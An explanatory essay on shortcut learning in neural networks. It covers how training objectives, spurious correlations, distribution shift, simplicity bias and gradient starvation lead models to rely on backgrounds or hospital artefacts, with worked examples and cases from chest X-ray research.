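# Shortcut learning and the coherence of learned world models

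## How models learn by prediction, and what "off-distribution" means

Shortcut learning is the tendency of machine-learning models to solve a task by rules that work on their training data but fail when conditions change. Image classifiers are the standard example. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) tested a commercial image-tagging service on photographs of cows. The service tagged a cow on an Alpine pasture as "cow" with 99% confidence. For a cow on a beach, its top five tags included water, beach and seashore, but no animal.

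Why do models that do very well on ordinary tests fail like this? And can a network that needs the grass to find the cow hold a coherent model of anything, whether animals in a landscape, the streets of a city or the position on a game board? The answers to both questions depend on what training rewards.

### What training minimises

A training set consists of examples that each pair an input $x$ with the right answer $y$. For an animal classifier, $x$ is a photograph and $y$ is a label such as "cow". The textbook *Alice's Adventures in a Differentiable Wonderland* (2024) states the usual assumption that every pair is drawn independently from one fixed probability distribution $p(x, y)$, called the training distribution. This distribution includes which features tend to occur together, so it covers the fact that cows mostly stand on grass as well as how cows look.

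The model is a function $f_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for its parameters, the adjustable numbers (often billions of them) that fix how it turns an input into an output. A loss $\ell$ measures how bad a single prediction is. Classifiers commonly use the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right label, so that a probability of 0.9 costs about 0.11 and a probability of 0.1 costs about 2.30. Training looks for the parameters that make the average loss over the $n$ examples as small as possible:

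$$\min_\theta \; L(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

The search method is gradient descent. At each step an algorithm computes, for every parameter, how the average loss would change if that parameter grew slightly, and then moves all the parameters a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \tau\,\nabla L(\theta_t)$$

Here $\tau$ is the step size. With large datasets, practitioners estimate the gradient at each step from a random subset of the examples (Peyré, 2025, *The Mathematics of Artificial Intelligence*).

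These formulas don't include the reason for an answer. A network that puts 0.9 on "cow" because of the horns has the same loss, 0.11, as one that does so because of the grass. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) illustrates this with a classifier of land birds and water birds, which receives images and labels but no explanation of what makes a bird a water bird.

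Language models are trained the same way. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model learns to predict each token from those before it. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) gives an example in which the input is "The quick brown fox" and the right answer is "jumps"; then "jumps" is added to the input and the right answer is "over". The loss is again the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Peyré observes that this objective has exactly the same form as the one for labelled images. Unlike with images, nobody has to write the labels, because the text already contains them.

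Developers call this long first stage pre-training. In fine-tuning, they continue gradient descent from the pre-trained parameters on a smaller set of examples chosen for a particular purpose. The tokens don't have to be words. Researchers also train networks to predict the next move in a game or the next turn on a route through a city.

### Features and representations

A feature is a property of the input that a model can compute and use for prediction. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a toy task in which each image contains either a star or a moon. In the training images, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The stars are also larger. A model could therefore tell the two apart equally well by shape, number of white pixels or location. Shape is the intended feature,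 the one the designers want the model to use because it stays predictive when conditions change. The simple network that Geirhos and colleagues trained used location.

A network computes layers of intermediate numbers between its input and its output. The numbers that an image produces at a layer are the network's representation of that image at that layer. Suppose one layer had only two units. The first gives 1 for objects on the stars' diagonal and 0 for objects on the moons' diagonal, and the second gives the number of white pixels. A star of 40 white pixels at the top right would then have the representation (1, 40), and a moon of 25 white pixels at the top left would have (0, 25). If later layers receive only these two numbers, shape can affect the answer only through the pixel count. Real representations have hundreds or thousands of numbers, and a single property is often spread across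 many of them, so interpreting them takes special methods.

### Why an ordinary test misses the problem

A low training loss doesn't show that a model will do well on new examples. A lookup table that stored every training example would reach the lowest possible training loss but be useless on anything new. Developers therefore test the model on a set of examples kept out of training. The average loss on this test set estimates the expected loss, which is the average over examples drawn from the distribution $p$.

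This guards against memorisation but not against reliance on the wrong feature, because the test examples come from the same $p$. If two rules give the same answer on every input that $p$ can produce, their expected losses under $p$ are equal, and more draws from $p$ will not distinguish them. In the toy task, location predicts the class as well in the test set as in the training set. The network did well on new images of the same sort, but its performance fell to chance when Geirhos and colleagues broke the link between location and class.

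In real data, the link between background and animal is rarely perfect. In a set of cow and camel photographs where 95% of the cows stand on grass and 95% of the camels do not, a rule that looks only for grass would score 95%. A mediocre cow detector might get the same score, as might some mixture of the two, so the score alone isn't enough to tell which of these the model is. To find out, someone has to separately score the exceptions in the test set, such as the cows on sand.

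In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) measured how much backgrounds can help a model classify images. They sorted photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, into nine broad classes and trained models on versions with the object removed. These models classified roughly 40–50% of images correctly, including ordinary images with the object present, compared with 11% for guessing. Backgrounds therefore help predict the class in the test set too, so using them can raise a model's score on an ordinary test.

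### Off-distribution: three kinds of change

Inputs are off-distribution when they come from a process that differs from the training distribution in a stated way. *Alice's Adventures in a Differentiable Wonderland* remarks that the training data for large language models are so broad that it becomes unclear which tasks lie inside the distribution and which outside. Saying that a model fails off-distribution is uninformative unless we also say what changed.

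**New backgrounds or sources.** In their main experiment, Beery and colleagues used images from wildlife cameras at twenty fixed locations in the American Southwest. They trained a classifier on images from ten locations, then tested it on images taken at those locations on different days and at nine new locations. The error rate was 19.06% at the training locations and 41.04% at the new ones, even though the species and region were the same.

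Even when the researchers cropped the images to the animal, the error rose from 8.14% to 19.56% at new camera sites, which suggests that the scenery doesn't explain the whole increase. New sites also have different lighting and viewing angles. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) reports a similar result for CLIP, a family of models that learn from pairs of images and captions. Their accuracy gap between animals in common and uncommon settings persisted after the researchers masked the background. A drop in accuracy at a new source is evidence that a model is fragile, but only weak evidence about which feature caused the drop.

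Data can be off-distribution even when all its features are familiar, if the correlations between them have changed. In Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in red or green, each colour is correlated with one label in training and with the opposite label in testing. Xiao and colleagues changed correlations in photographs by pasting objects onto other backgrounds. Models trained on ImageNet were 6 to 14 percentage points less accurate when the background came from a random class than when it came from another image of the object's own class. Both conditions involve cutting and pasting, so the difference isolates the effect of the background better than a change of camera site does. For 87.5% of the objects, they could find at least one background that made a model answer with the background's class instead.

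Newer models also depend on backgrounds. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) pasted objects onto backgrounds from categories at varying distances from the object's own, where distance measures how differently classifiers treat two categories. Across 35 models, accuracy fell by roughly 9 to 19 points from the closest pairings to the most distant. Given backgrounds with no object, six representative models still predicted the correct class 13.3% of the time on average, out of about a thousand possible classes. On a minority of backgrounds, more often human environments than natural scenes, accuracy instead rose with distance, and Bersch and colleagues do not know why.

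*OoD-Bench* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2021) defines the two kinds of change described so far mathematically. Let $z$ be a value of some feature that does not itself determine the label, such as the background, and let $p$ and $q$ be the probabilities in training and in testing. New sources bring values that occur only in training or only in testing, so that $p(z)\,q(z) = 0$. Ye and colleagues call this diversity shift. In correlation shift, $z$ occurs in both, but the label probabilities given $z$ differ, so that $p(y \mid z) \neq q(y \mid z)$ for some label $y$.

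Most existing datasets showed mainly one shift or the other (the wildlife camera data fell under diversity shift). Most of the special training methods tested beat plain average-loss training on at most one of the two groups of datasets. This suggests that the two shifts are separate problems and that success on one is a poor guide to success on the other.

**New tasks on the same domain.** The task can also change while the inputs stay the same. The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) follows a common convention in which a domain consists of the possible inputs and their probabilities, and a task consists of the possible answers and the function that links inputs to them. For example, researchers might take a network that predicts the next move from lists of chess moves and fine-tune it on a few examples to report how many pieces remain on the board. The move lists themselves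 are not off-distribution, but the joint distribution of inputs and answers has changed. The experiment tests whether anything the network computed for the old task helps with the new one.

### Probes and interventions

These tests all measure behaviour. Researchers can also examine a network's representations, most commonly with a probe, a simple model trained to predict a chosen property from the network's internal activity. They run the unchanged network on many inputs, record the activity at some layer, and train the probe to predict, for instance, whether a word is a noun. If the probe does well on new inputs, the activity contains information about the property. If it does badly, either the information is absent or the probe was too simple to extract it.

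A good score can still be misleading, because a flexible enough probe may memorise the answers itself. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes a check in which researchers also train the probe on randomly assigned labels and measure how much better it does on the real ones. Linear probes, which only take a weighted sum of the activity, tend to show a larger gap than complex ones.

A harder problem is that a network can contain information without using it. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) gives a small example. A network takes three numbers $i$, $j$ and $k$ and outputs their sum. Its middle layer has three units, which compute $i+j$, $i+j+k$ and $k$, and its output is the middle unit multiplied by 1 plus the two outer units multiplied by 0. For the inputs 2, 3 and 4, the units hold 5, 9 and 4, and the output is 9. The first unit has no effect on the output, so the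 network doesn't produce the sum by adding the first two numbers and then the third, even though a probe on that unit recovers $i+j$ perfectly.

An intervention, a deliberate change to the internal activity, reveals this. If we overwrite the first unit with 100, the output is still 9, but if we overwrite the middle unit with 20, the output becomes 20. Researchers test large networks in the same way. They use a probe to locate a property in the representation, alter or erase it, and check whether the output changes as predicted.

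Interventions have produced mixed results. Belinkov describes an experiment in which Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe for grammatical number to adjust a language model's activity, and the model got better at matching verbs to their subjects. Elazar and colleagues erased properties such as part of speech and found that removing a property that a probe could read easily did not necessarily do much harm to the model's predictions. Interventions are also imprecise. An edit may leave traces of the target property or damage other properties, so *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) proposes measuring how complete and how selective each method is.

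In the background experiments too, a network sometimes held information that it failed to use. Bersch and colleagues examined a vision transformer, a network that divides an image into patches and combines them into one answer, and decoded which class each patch favoured. In some of the network's errors, many patches favoured the correct class, and that class was among the network's top five answers in 98.7% of these cases. A rule that sometimes replaced the network's top answer with its second choice, based partly on the position of the supporting patches, raised accuracy by 5.7 points on the sample they used to choose the rule. It remains unsettled why the evidence in the patches doesn't lead to the correct answer.

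## What counts as a shortcut

Any classifier implements a decision rule, a mapping from inputs to answers. Geirhos and colleagues sort such rules by how far their success extends. Take the task of telling water birds from land birds in photographs, where most water birds appear over water and most land birds over land:

| Rule for answering "water bird" | Training photographs | New photographs of the same sort | Birds moved to the other background |
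|--|--|--|--|
| The image contains a dark pixel | fails | fails | fails |
| The image matches a stored photograph of a water bird | succeeds | fails | fails |
| There is water behind the bird | succeeds | succeeds | fails |
| The bird has a water bird's body | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds |

The rule about water is the shortcut, and the rule about the body is the intended one.

Few real rules succeed or fail completely, so it helps to put this in terms of expected loss. Write $R_p(f)$ for the expected loss of a rule $f$ on the training distribution $p$, $R_q(f)$ for its expected loss on some changed distribution $q$, and $f^*$ for the intended rule. Then $f$ is a shortcut with respect to $q$ if

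$$R_p(f) \lesssim R_p(f^*) \quad\text{but}\quad R_q(f) \gg R_q(f^*).$$

In words, $f$ does about as well as the intended rule in training, or better, but much worse than it after the change. Someone has to choose $q$ and $f^*$, which don't describe the model, and most of the hard cases depend on that choice.

### Neighbouring terms

**Overfitting** means doing well on the training examples and badly on new ones from the same distribution. An ordinary test would expose a network that had memorised its bird photographs, but not one that relied on water to identify the birds.

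A model takes a shortcut when it relies on a **spurious correlation** in its data. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* calls a correlation between the label and a feature spurious if the feature isn't relevant to solving the task in the intended way, even if the correlation is perfect. Some of these correlations exist in the world, like the one between water birds and water. Others come from the way people collected the data, for instance if only the water-bird photographs carry a photographer's signature. More careful collection would remove the correlation with the signature, but a representative sample of the world's birds would still show water birds mostly on water.

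In the survey, a shortcut appears when a model bases its decisions on a spurious correlation. Geirhos and colleagues also require that the model's decision rule fail somewhere. Only the first definition covers a model that relies on an irrelevant feature that stays predictive wherever anyone tests it. The medical cases below include such models.

A **confounder**, in the causal sense, is a common cause of two things that makes them correlate. A bird's anatomy determines both where it lives and whether we class it as a water bird, so anatomy is the confounder and habitat is the feature a shortcut would use. Many machine-learning papers call the habitat the confounder, which the survey advises against. A shortcut can also arise without a confounder. If a conservation programme ringed the legs of water birds only, being a water bird would cause the ring directly, and a model that relied on rings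 would fail when the programme ended.

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure **underspecified** if it could return many different models with about the same score on held-out data from the training distribution. For example, if every water bird in the training set is on water and every land bird is on land, a network could fit the data by learning either the rule about bodies or the rule about water. The next section discusses what determines which rule it learns.

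They contrast this with a structural conflict, where the spurious feature improves the ordinary score. If a tenth of the birds are too blurred to make out, the best-scoring model has to use the water as well. One of their examples is a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks reflected the doctors' judgement, which may have rested partly on information missing from the image.

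If structural conflict explained all of a model's defects, identically trained models should have the same ones. D'Amour and colleagues tested this by training 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, changing only the random seed, which determines the initial parameters, among other things. On ordinary ImageNet test images, the copies' accuracy averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. The copies therefore differed in ways that the ordinary test missed, but the drop they shared, about 56 points, was far larger than the differences between them. Retraining with new seeds explores only some of the models that a procedure could return, so the spread is a lower bound on how much those models could differ. Still, the experiment gives little reason to think that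 the choice of seed explains most of the fragility.

The random seed can also change how much a model relies on a particular shortcut. In one test of sentence similarity, 100 versions of the language model BERT all scored between 0.87 and 0.90. But the correlation between a version's gender associations for occupations and the real share of women in those occupations ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

Underspecification can cause failures that involve no shortcut. In a simple epidemic model that D'Amour and colleagues analyse, early infections grow at the rate $\beta - 1/D$, where $\beta$ is the transmission rate and $D$ is how long people stay infectious. A transmission rate of 0.3 per day with 10 infectious days gives a growth rate of 0.2, and so does a rate of 0.7 with 2 days. Early case counts can't distinguish these two pairs, but the first implies a peak with about 30% of the population infected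 at once, and the second a peak of under 5%. A model fitted to the early counts can therefore get the peak wrong without relying on any irrelevant feature.

### Two cases from chest X-rays

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American sources. They trained neural networks on images from Mount Sinai Hospital and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, and kept images from Indiana University's network as an outside test. The labels, derived from radiologists' reports, were positive for pneumonia in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images but only 1.2% of the NIH ones.

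The score was the AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen image with pneumonia above a randomly chosen image without it. Guessing gives 0.5. A network trained on images from Mount Sinai and NIH scored 0.931 on new patients from the two hospitals combined, and 0.815 at Indiana. It did no worse at Indiana than at either training hospital taken separately, where it scored 0.805 (Mount Sinai) and 0.733 (NIH). The combined score was misleading because most of the positive images in the combined test set came from Mount Sinai and most of the negative ones from NIH. A rule that ranked those images by hospital alone, ignoring their content, scored 0.861.

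Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify which of the two hospitals an image came from, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the images from each. A metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture helped, but wasn't necessary. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of about 36 per image were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% certainty.

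They then varied the correlation between hospital and pneumonia. Each new training set had 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. When both hospitals had that rate, the AUC was 0.739 on new patients from the two hospitals and 0.732 at Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on new patients from the two hospitals and fell to 0.641 at Indiana. The rise is good evidence that the networks used the hospital to predict pneumonia, because the researchers changed only the rates. The fall is less certain, because Indiana contributed just 39 images with pneumonia and the confidence intervals of the two Indiana scores overlap.

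Overfitting doesn't explain these results. Zech and colleagues stopped training when performance on held-out images stopped improving, and every score comes from patients outside the training set.

The early COVID-19 detectors learned from data with an even stronger correlation of this kind. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) built a dataset in the usual way, with 408 positive X-rays from a public collection of images from publications and websites, and about 112,000 negative ones from NIH. Any systematic difference between the two sources predicted the diagnosis perfectly. In their second dataset, both the positive and negative images came from the Valencia region of Spain. When they trained on one dataset and tested on the other, the AUC fell from 0.992 to 0.76 in one direction and from 0.995 to 0.70 in the other. Using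 simpler models or a stricter definition of a positive image did not improve the results.

The researchers edited images to find out what the networks used. X-rays usually carry a marker showing which side is left or right, and its style differed between the sources. When the researchers swapped the markers between one positive and one negative image, the network's estimated probability of COVID-19 for the negative image rose from about one in a million to about one half. Nearly all of 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size changed the estimate less. Moving the shoulders in another negative image to the top corners, where they tended to be in positive images, also raised the estimate. The networks may have used real signs of disease as well, since maps of the influential pixels sometimes highlighted the lungs.

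Some of the irrelevant features stayed predictive in the other dataset. Patients' positions differed between positive and negative images similarly in both datasets. Networks could also identify a patient's sex, and the direction the X-ray passed through the body, at hospitals they hadn't trained on. Part of the 0.76 may therefore rest on shortcuts too. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the performance came from genuine signs of COVID-19. They found that about half of the performance above chance was lost, but didn't measure how much of the rest depended on features like these.

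How data is collected seems to strongly affect whether it contains shortcuts. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* reports that either image sharpness or contrast alone could separate positive from negative X-rays in COVIDx, an open dataset that computer scientists had compiled, but neither could in three datasets that medical professionals had curated.

### Hard cases

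A background can be real evidence about an animal. Suppose water birds and land birds are equally common, and 95% of water birds but only 5% of land birds appear over water. If a distant silhouette could be either, water behind it makes the odds 19 to 1 in favour of a water bird, and an experienced birdwatcher would use that information too. If the bird is close and its body favours "land bird" by 1,000 to 1, water behind it lowers those odds to about 53 to 1 (assuming body and background are independent within each kind), so the answer is still "land bird".

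So a model that weighed both sources of evidence correctly would rarely misclassify a clearly visible bird on the wrong background. It would misclassify silhouettes on the wrong background, but a rule based on the body could only guess at those. This model uses the background but doesn't do much worse than the intended rule where that rule works. I think the definition that requires failure handles this case better than the one that forbids any use of an irrelevant feature.

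The tagging service that found no animal on the beach fails even this lenient standard, since the cow was in plain view.

The hospital in the pneumonia study is a similar case, because a patient's prior risk depends on where the X-ray was taken. If a model were used only at those two hospitals, and their rates stayed the same, knowing the hospital would improve its probability estimates. It would not help a doctor at Mount Sinai decide which of that day's patients have pneumonia, because the hospital is the same for all of them. Part of the difference in rates was also an artefact of labelling, because the Mount Sinai labels counted cases where a radiologist had only raised pneumonia as a possibility.

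Zech and colleagues describe a harder variant. Chest tubes treat a collapsed lung, so they often appear in X-rays labelled with that condition, and a network might learn to detect the tube. Hospitals everywhere use chest tubes, so the rule could pass the usual check for shortcuts, which is to test the network at new hospitals. But it would fail on patients who have just arrived in an emergency department and have no tube yet, and those are the patients who need the diagnosis. The relevant $q$ here is a change in the stage of treatment.

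The third case involves patterns that people can't see. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly, often imperceptibly, so that a model gets it wrong. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, trace many such errors to features that are predictive but easy to flip. With labels $y = \pm 1$, they call a feature $f$ useful if it correlates with the label, so that $\mathbb{E}[y \cdot f(x)] \geq \rho$ for some $\rho > 0$. It is robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst small change $\delta$ from an allowed set $\Delta(x)$:

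$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \geq \gamma \quad\text{for some } \gamma > 0.$$

Useful features that fail this second condition are non-robust.

To show that such features carry real information, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks mislabelled. For example, they altered a picture of a dog imperceptibly until an existing classifier classified it as a cat, then labelled it "cat". They trained a new network only on such images and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled ones. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the new network got 63.3% right when they had picked the false labels at random, compared with 95.3% for normal training and 10% for guessing.

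A little visible information about the new label might have leaked into the images in that version. In a second version, every class received one fixed false label, so all dogs might be labeled cats. Anything the network learned from the visible animal would lower its score on the ordinary test, but it scored 43.7%. The imperceptible patterns must therefore predict the true class in ordinary photographs. The philosophical paper *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) also concludes that these features are not just a product of overfitting to noise in one training set.

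Whether a rule based on them is a shortcut depends on $q$. The rule is a shortcut if $q$ consists of deliberately tampered photographs, because the animal's visible shape would still give the right answer. It is not a shortcut if $q$ consists of new, untampered photographs from the same source, and the only objection to it in that case is that people can't see what the network uses.

### A fact about the model or a mismatch with a purpose?

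Geirhos and colleagues write that the intended rule lies "in the eye of the beholder". In the bird survey, if the designers had wanted to sort photographs by habitat, the background would be the relevant feature and the bird's body the spurious one. The same network, with the same parameters, would then be using the intended rule instead of a shortcut. Ilyas and colleagues take a similar view of adversarial examples, which they call a "human phenomenon" because nothing in the standard training objective makes ears or a tail a better feature than an imperceptible pattern that predicts equally well.

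However, much of what people report about shortcuts doesn't depend on what anyone wants. Whether swapping a marker changes the output is a matter of fact. Models that differ only in their random seed can rely on a stereotype to different degrees, although their designers, data and purpose are the same, so the difference has to be in the models. Once someone has specified $q$, the loss on $q$ is as objective as the loss on $p$.

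Purposes aren't arbitrary either. D'Amour and colleagues observe that medical diagnosis needs models that capture causal relations, which hold up when circumstances change. In language processing, they add, the requirements depend on the application. Answering questions requires knowledge of the world, while translation requires isolating the meaning of the text. A hospital that wants to diagnose collapsed lungs in untreated patients can't simply decide that a chest tube is a good sign of one, because the tube is part of the treatment.

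Both answers are right about part of the definition. The purpose fixes $f^*$ and determines which changes matter, but whether the rule fails under those changes depends on the model and the world. Only this second, factual part matters for coherence. A network that sorts birds by habitat might represent habitats coherently even if it identifies species poorly. To argue that its shortcut makes it incoherent, one would have to identify the differences between situations that it ignores and show that the domain it is supposed to model depends on them.

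## Why training favours shortcuts

The training loss is the same for the intended rule and a shortcut that fits the data equally well, so a network could learn either. But networks also often rely on a shortcut that fits the data slightly worse than the intended rule would. A model with only two weights can show how this happens.

### A shortcut in two weights

Suppose the label $y$ is $+1$ for a cow and $-1$ for a camel, and the model receives two numbers for each photograph. The intended feature, the animal's shape, always equals $y$. The shortcut, the background, equals $5y$ in 95% of the photographs and $-5y$ in the other 5%. The factor of 5 represents whatever makes the background more prominent in the input, such as covering more pixels than the animal.

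Logistic regression multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results to get a score, $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$. The model predicts "cow" when the score is positive. The margin $m$ is the score times $y$, so it is positive when the answer is right. The loss is $\log(1+e^{-m})$. The margin is $w_1+5w_2$ for ordinary photographs and $w_1-5w_2$ for the exceptions.

Write $q(m) = 1/(1+e^{m})$ for the probability that the model gives to the wrong label. The gradients, with their signs reversed so that a positive number means the weight grows, are

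$$g_1 = 0.95\,q(w_1+5w_2) + 0.05\,q(w_1-5w_2),$$
$$g_2 = 5\,\big[\,0.95\,q(w_1+5w_2) - 0.05\,q(w_1-5w_2)\,\big].$$

Training starts with both weights at 0, so $q$ is 0.5 for every photograph. This gives $g_1 = 0.5$ and $g_2 = 5 \times (0.475 - 0.025) = 2.25$. One step at rate 0.1 moves the weights to $w_1 = 0.05$ and $w_2 = 0.225$. Ordinary photographs now have a margin of $0.05 + 1.125 = 1.175$, and exceptions have a margin of $0.05 - 1.125 = -1.075$. The model therefore gets all the exceptions wrong, although shape alone would classify every photograph correctly.

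At the new weights, $g_1 = 0.95 \times 0.236 + 0.05 \times 0.746 \approx 0.26$. The weight on shape is still tiny, but its gradient has almost halved because the background already gives most photographs a fairly low loss. The model starts to get the exceptions right only when $w_1$ exceeds $5w_2$, which takes more than 200 steps of this size.

In *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) studied the case where some choice of weights classifies every training example correctly. They proved that as training continues, gradient descent on this loss makes the weights grow without limit, while their direction approaches that of the max-margin solution. That solution is the smallest weights (those with the smallest $w_1^2 + w_2^2$) that give every example a margin of at least 1.

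With the exceptions in the training set, the weights must satisfy both $w_1 + 5w_2 \geq 1$ and $w_1 - 5w_2 \geq 1$. Adding the two gives $w_1 \geq 1$, so the smallest solution is $(1, 0)$, which is the intended rule. A single exception would be enough, because the limit doesn't depend on how often each kind of photograph occurs.

If there are no exceptions, only the first inequality remains, and the smallest solution is $(1/26,\ 5/26)$. Its squared length is 1/26, compared with 1 for the intended rule. It gives every flipped photograph a margin of $1/26 - 25/26 = -24/26$, so it gets them all wrong.

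Practical training often stops long before the limit, which Soudry and colleagues showed the weights approach only logarithmically. Developers also commonly stop when performance on held-out data levels off. If those data come from the same distribution as the training data, learning the exceptions can improve that performance by at most five percentage points.

Even unlimited training won't help if the model can memorise the exceptions. Real photographs contain far more than two numbers, and each has details that no other photograph shares. Suppose each exception has a mark of its own, such as a speck of dust, which the model receives as an extra feature equal to $10y$ for that photograph and 0 for all others. With $k$ exceptions, the max-margin weights become

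$$w_{\text{shape}} = \frac{k+1}{k+26}, \qquad w_{\text{background}} = \frac{5}{k+26}, \qquad w_{\text{each mark}} = \frac{5}{k+26}.$$

With one exception in the training set, the weights on shape, background and the mark are 2/27, 5/27 and 5/27. The model classifies the memorised exception correctly, with a margin of $(2 - 25 + 50)/27 = 1$. But a new cow on sand doesn't have the mark, so its margin is $-23/27$. The model fails on new exceptions whenever the training set has fewer than 24 of them, even though its training accuracy is 100%. With more than 24, classifying them by shape takes less weight than memorising them all.

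### Simple and prominent features

In real networks, the features also differ in how complicated a rule they require. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measures a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify by it. A linear feature, with all the positive examples on one side and the negative ones on the other, needs one piece, while a feature whose classes alternate in five bands needs four.

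Shah and colleagues built datasets with one linear feature and many banded ones, each sufficient on its own to predict the label perfectly. To find out which features a trained network relied on, they shuffled a feature's values among the examples, which breaks its link with the label. Shuffling the linear feature reduced performance to chance. Shuffling all the banded features at once had no effect, even when there were 249 of them. The networks could learn the banded features, since they reached 100% accuracy on datasets without the linear one.

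Four standard image networks were trained on images that showed a handwritten 0 above a car or a handwritten 1 above a truck. All four used only the digit to classify the images, even though one of them told cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when trained on the vehicles alone.

In another experiment, the linear feature could correctly classify only 95% of the examples, while every banded feature could classify all of them. The networks still used only the linear feature and scored about 95% on ordinary test data. This is an extreme case of simplicity bias, since the simple rule is less accurate than the alternatives even on the training distribution. Training accuracy was at least 98%, so the networks must have fitted most of the remaining examples in a way that didn't generalize.

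It is less certain how far these results extend to natural data. Shah and colleagues only hypothesise that spurious features in real datasets are simple, and in natural datasets it is hard even to say what the features are. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) defines the bias rigorously, but only for networks with a single hidden layer.

Simplicity in this sense doesn't explain the two-weight example, where both features are linear and the only difference is that the background is five times larger. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes how reliably a feature indicates the label (its predictivity) from how easily a model can extract it from the input (its availability). Availability is broader than simplicity, because a feature is more available if its values are larger, if the input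 repeats it, or if recovering it takes fewer nonlinear steps.

They generated data with two features and compared each network with the statistically optimal classifier, which may itself make some use of the shortcut. When both features predicted the label 90% of the time, networks relied more on the more available feature than the optimal classifier did. When the gap in availability was large enough, networks preferred a shortcut that was less predictive than the intended feature. Deeper networks were more biased toward the more available feature.

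Size can lead an image network to rely on a less predictive feature. Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square, each with a colour that indicated the class, and the network relied on the larger shape even when its colour was less predictive. Backgrounds usually take up more of a photograph than animals do, which may be one reason networks rely on backgrounds. In Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water scenes, removing the background's colour or patches of the background made networks more accurate on birds whose background didn't match their habitat.

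They also derived a formula for very wide networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero. Let $a_i$ be how much the data amplify feature $i$, and let $\mu_i$ be a number that grows with its predictivity. The network is biased towards the more available feature when

$$(a_1^2\mu_1^2 - a_2^2\mu_2^2)(a_1 - a_2) > 0.$$

This always holds for two equally predictive features. A feature that is right 85% of the time has $\mu \approx 1.04$, and one that is right 90% of the time has $\mu \approx 1.28$, so the weaker feature needs only about 1.24 times the amplification. But the derivation uses several approximations, and the difference between the features first appears in the ninth derivative of the sensitivity measure, so the derivation is better evidence for the direction of the bias than for its size.

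The same analysis predicts no bias for linear networks, and linear models showed little in the experiments. The classes there overlapped, so no weights could classify every example correctly, and the loss had its minimum at finite weights. In that case, making a feature five times larger makes its final weight five times smaller, so its contribution to the output stays the same. The two-weight model is also linear, but it strongly favoured the larger feature because training either stopped early or used data with no exceptions, which many different weights fit perfectly.

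Availability and predictivity are not fully independent. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that the measured availability of a shortcut rises with its correlation with the true label. In Waterbirds, the paper's measure failed to detect a shortcut that the network learned later than another.

Researchers disagree about where the preference for simple functions comes from. According to *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), some researchers found it in untrained networks with random weights and attributed it to activation functions such as ReLU. If they are right, gradient descent is not the only source of this preference.

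### How one feature slows the learning of another

After one step of the two-weight example, the gradient for shape had nearly halved because the background already accounted for most photographs. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect gradient starvation. In *Gradient Starvation* (2020), Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues define it by the end result of training: one feature starves another if strengthening the first reduces the trained model's response to the second.

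The two-weight model without exceptions fits this definition. If the background equals $By$, the max-margin weight on shape is $1/(1+B^2)$, which falls from 1/2 at $B=1$ to 1/26 at $B=5$ and 1/101 at $B=10$. Pezeshki and colleagues prove that starvation occurs in a simplified, linearised network trained with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, when two features are coupled and differ in strength.

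A tiny change in the data can cause a network to learn a shortcut. In one experiment, a network with 500 hidden units was trained on points in a plane and learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When the points were moved slightly so that a straight line could just separate the classes, the network used only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training, a different optimiser and several standard regularisation methods did not restore the curved boundary.

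On Colored MNIST, ordinary training reached 91.1% on the training images but 23.7% on test images with the colour correlation reversed. A network trained on grey digits reached 73.0%. A quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong, so shape could predict at most 75% of them, while colour predicted 80–90% in training. The gap isn't clear evidence of gradient starvation, because the rule that scored best in training had to use colour.

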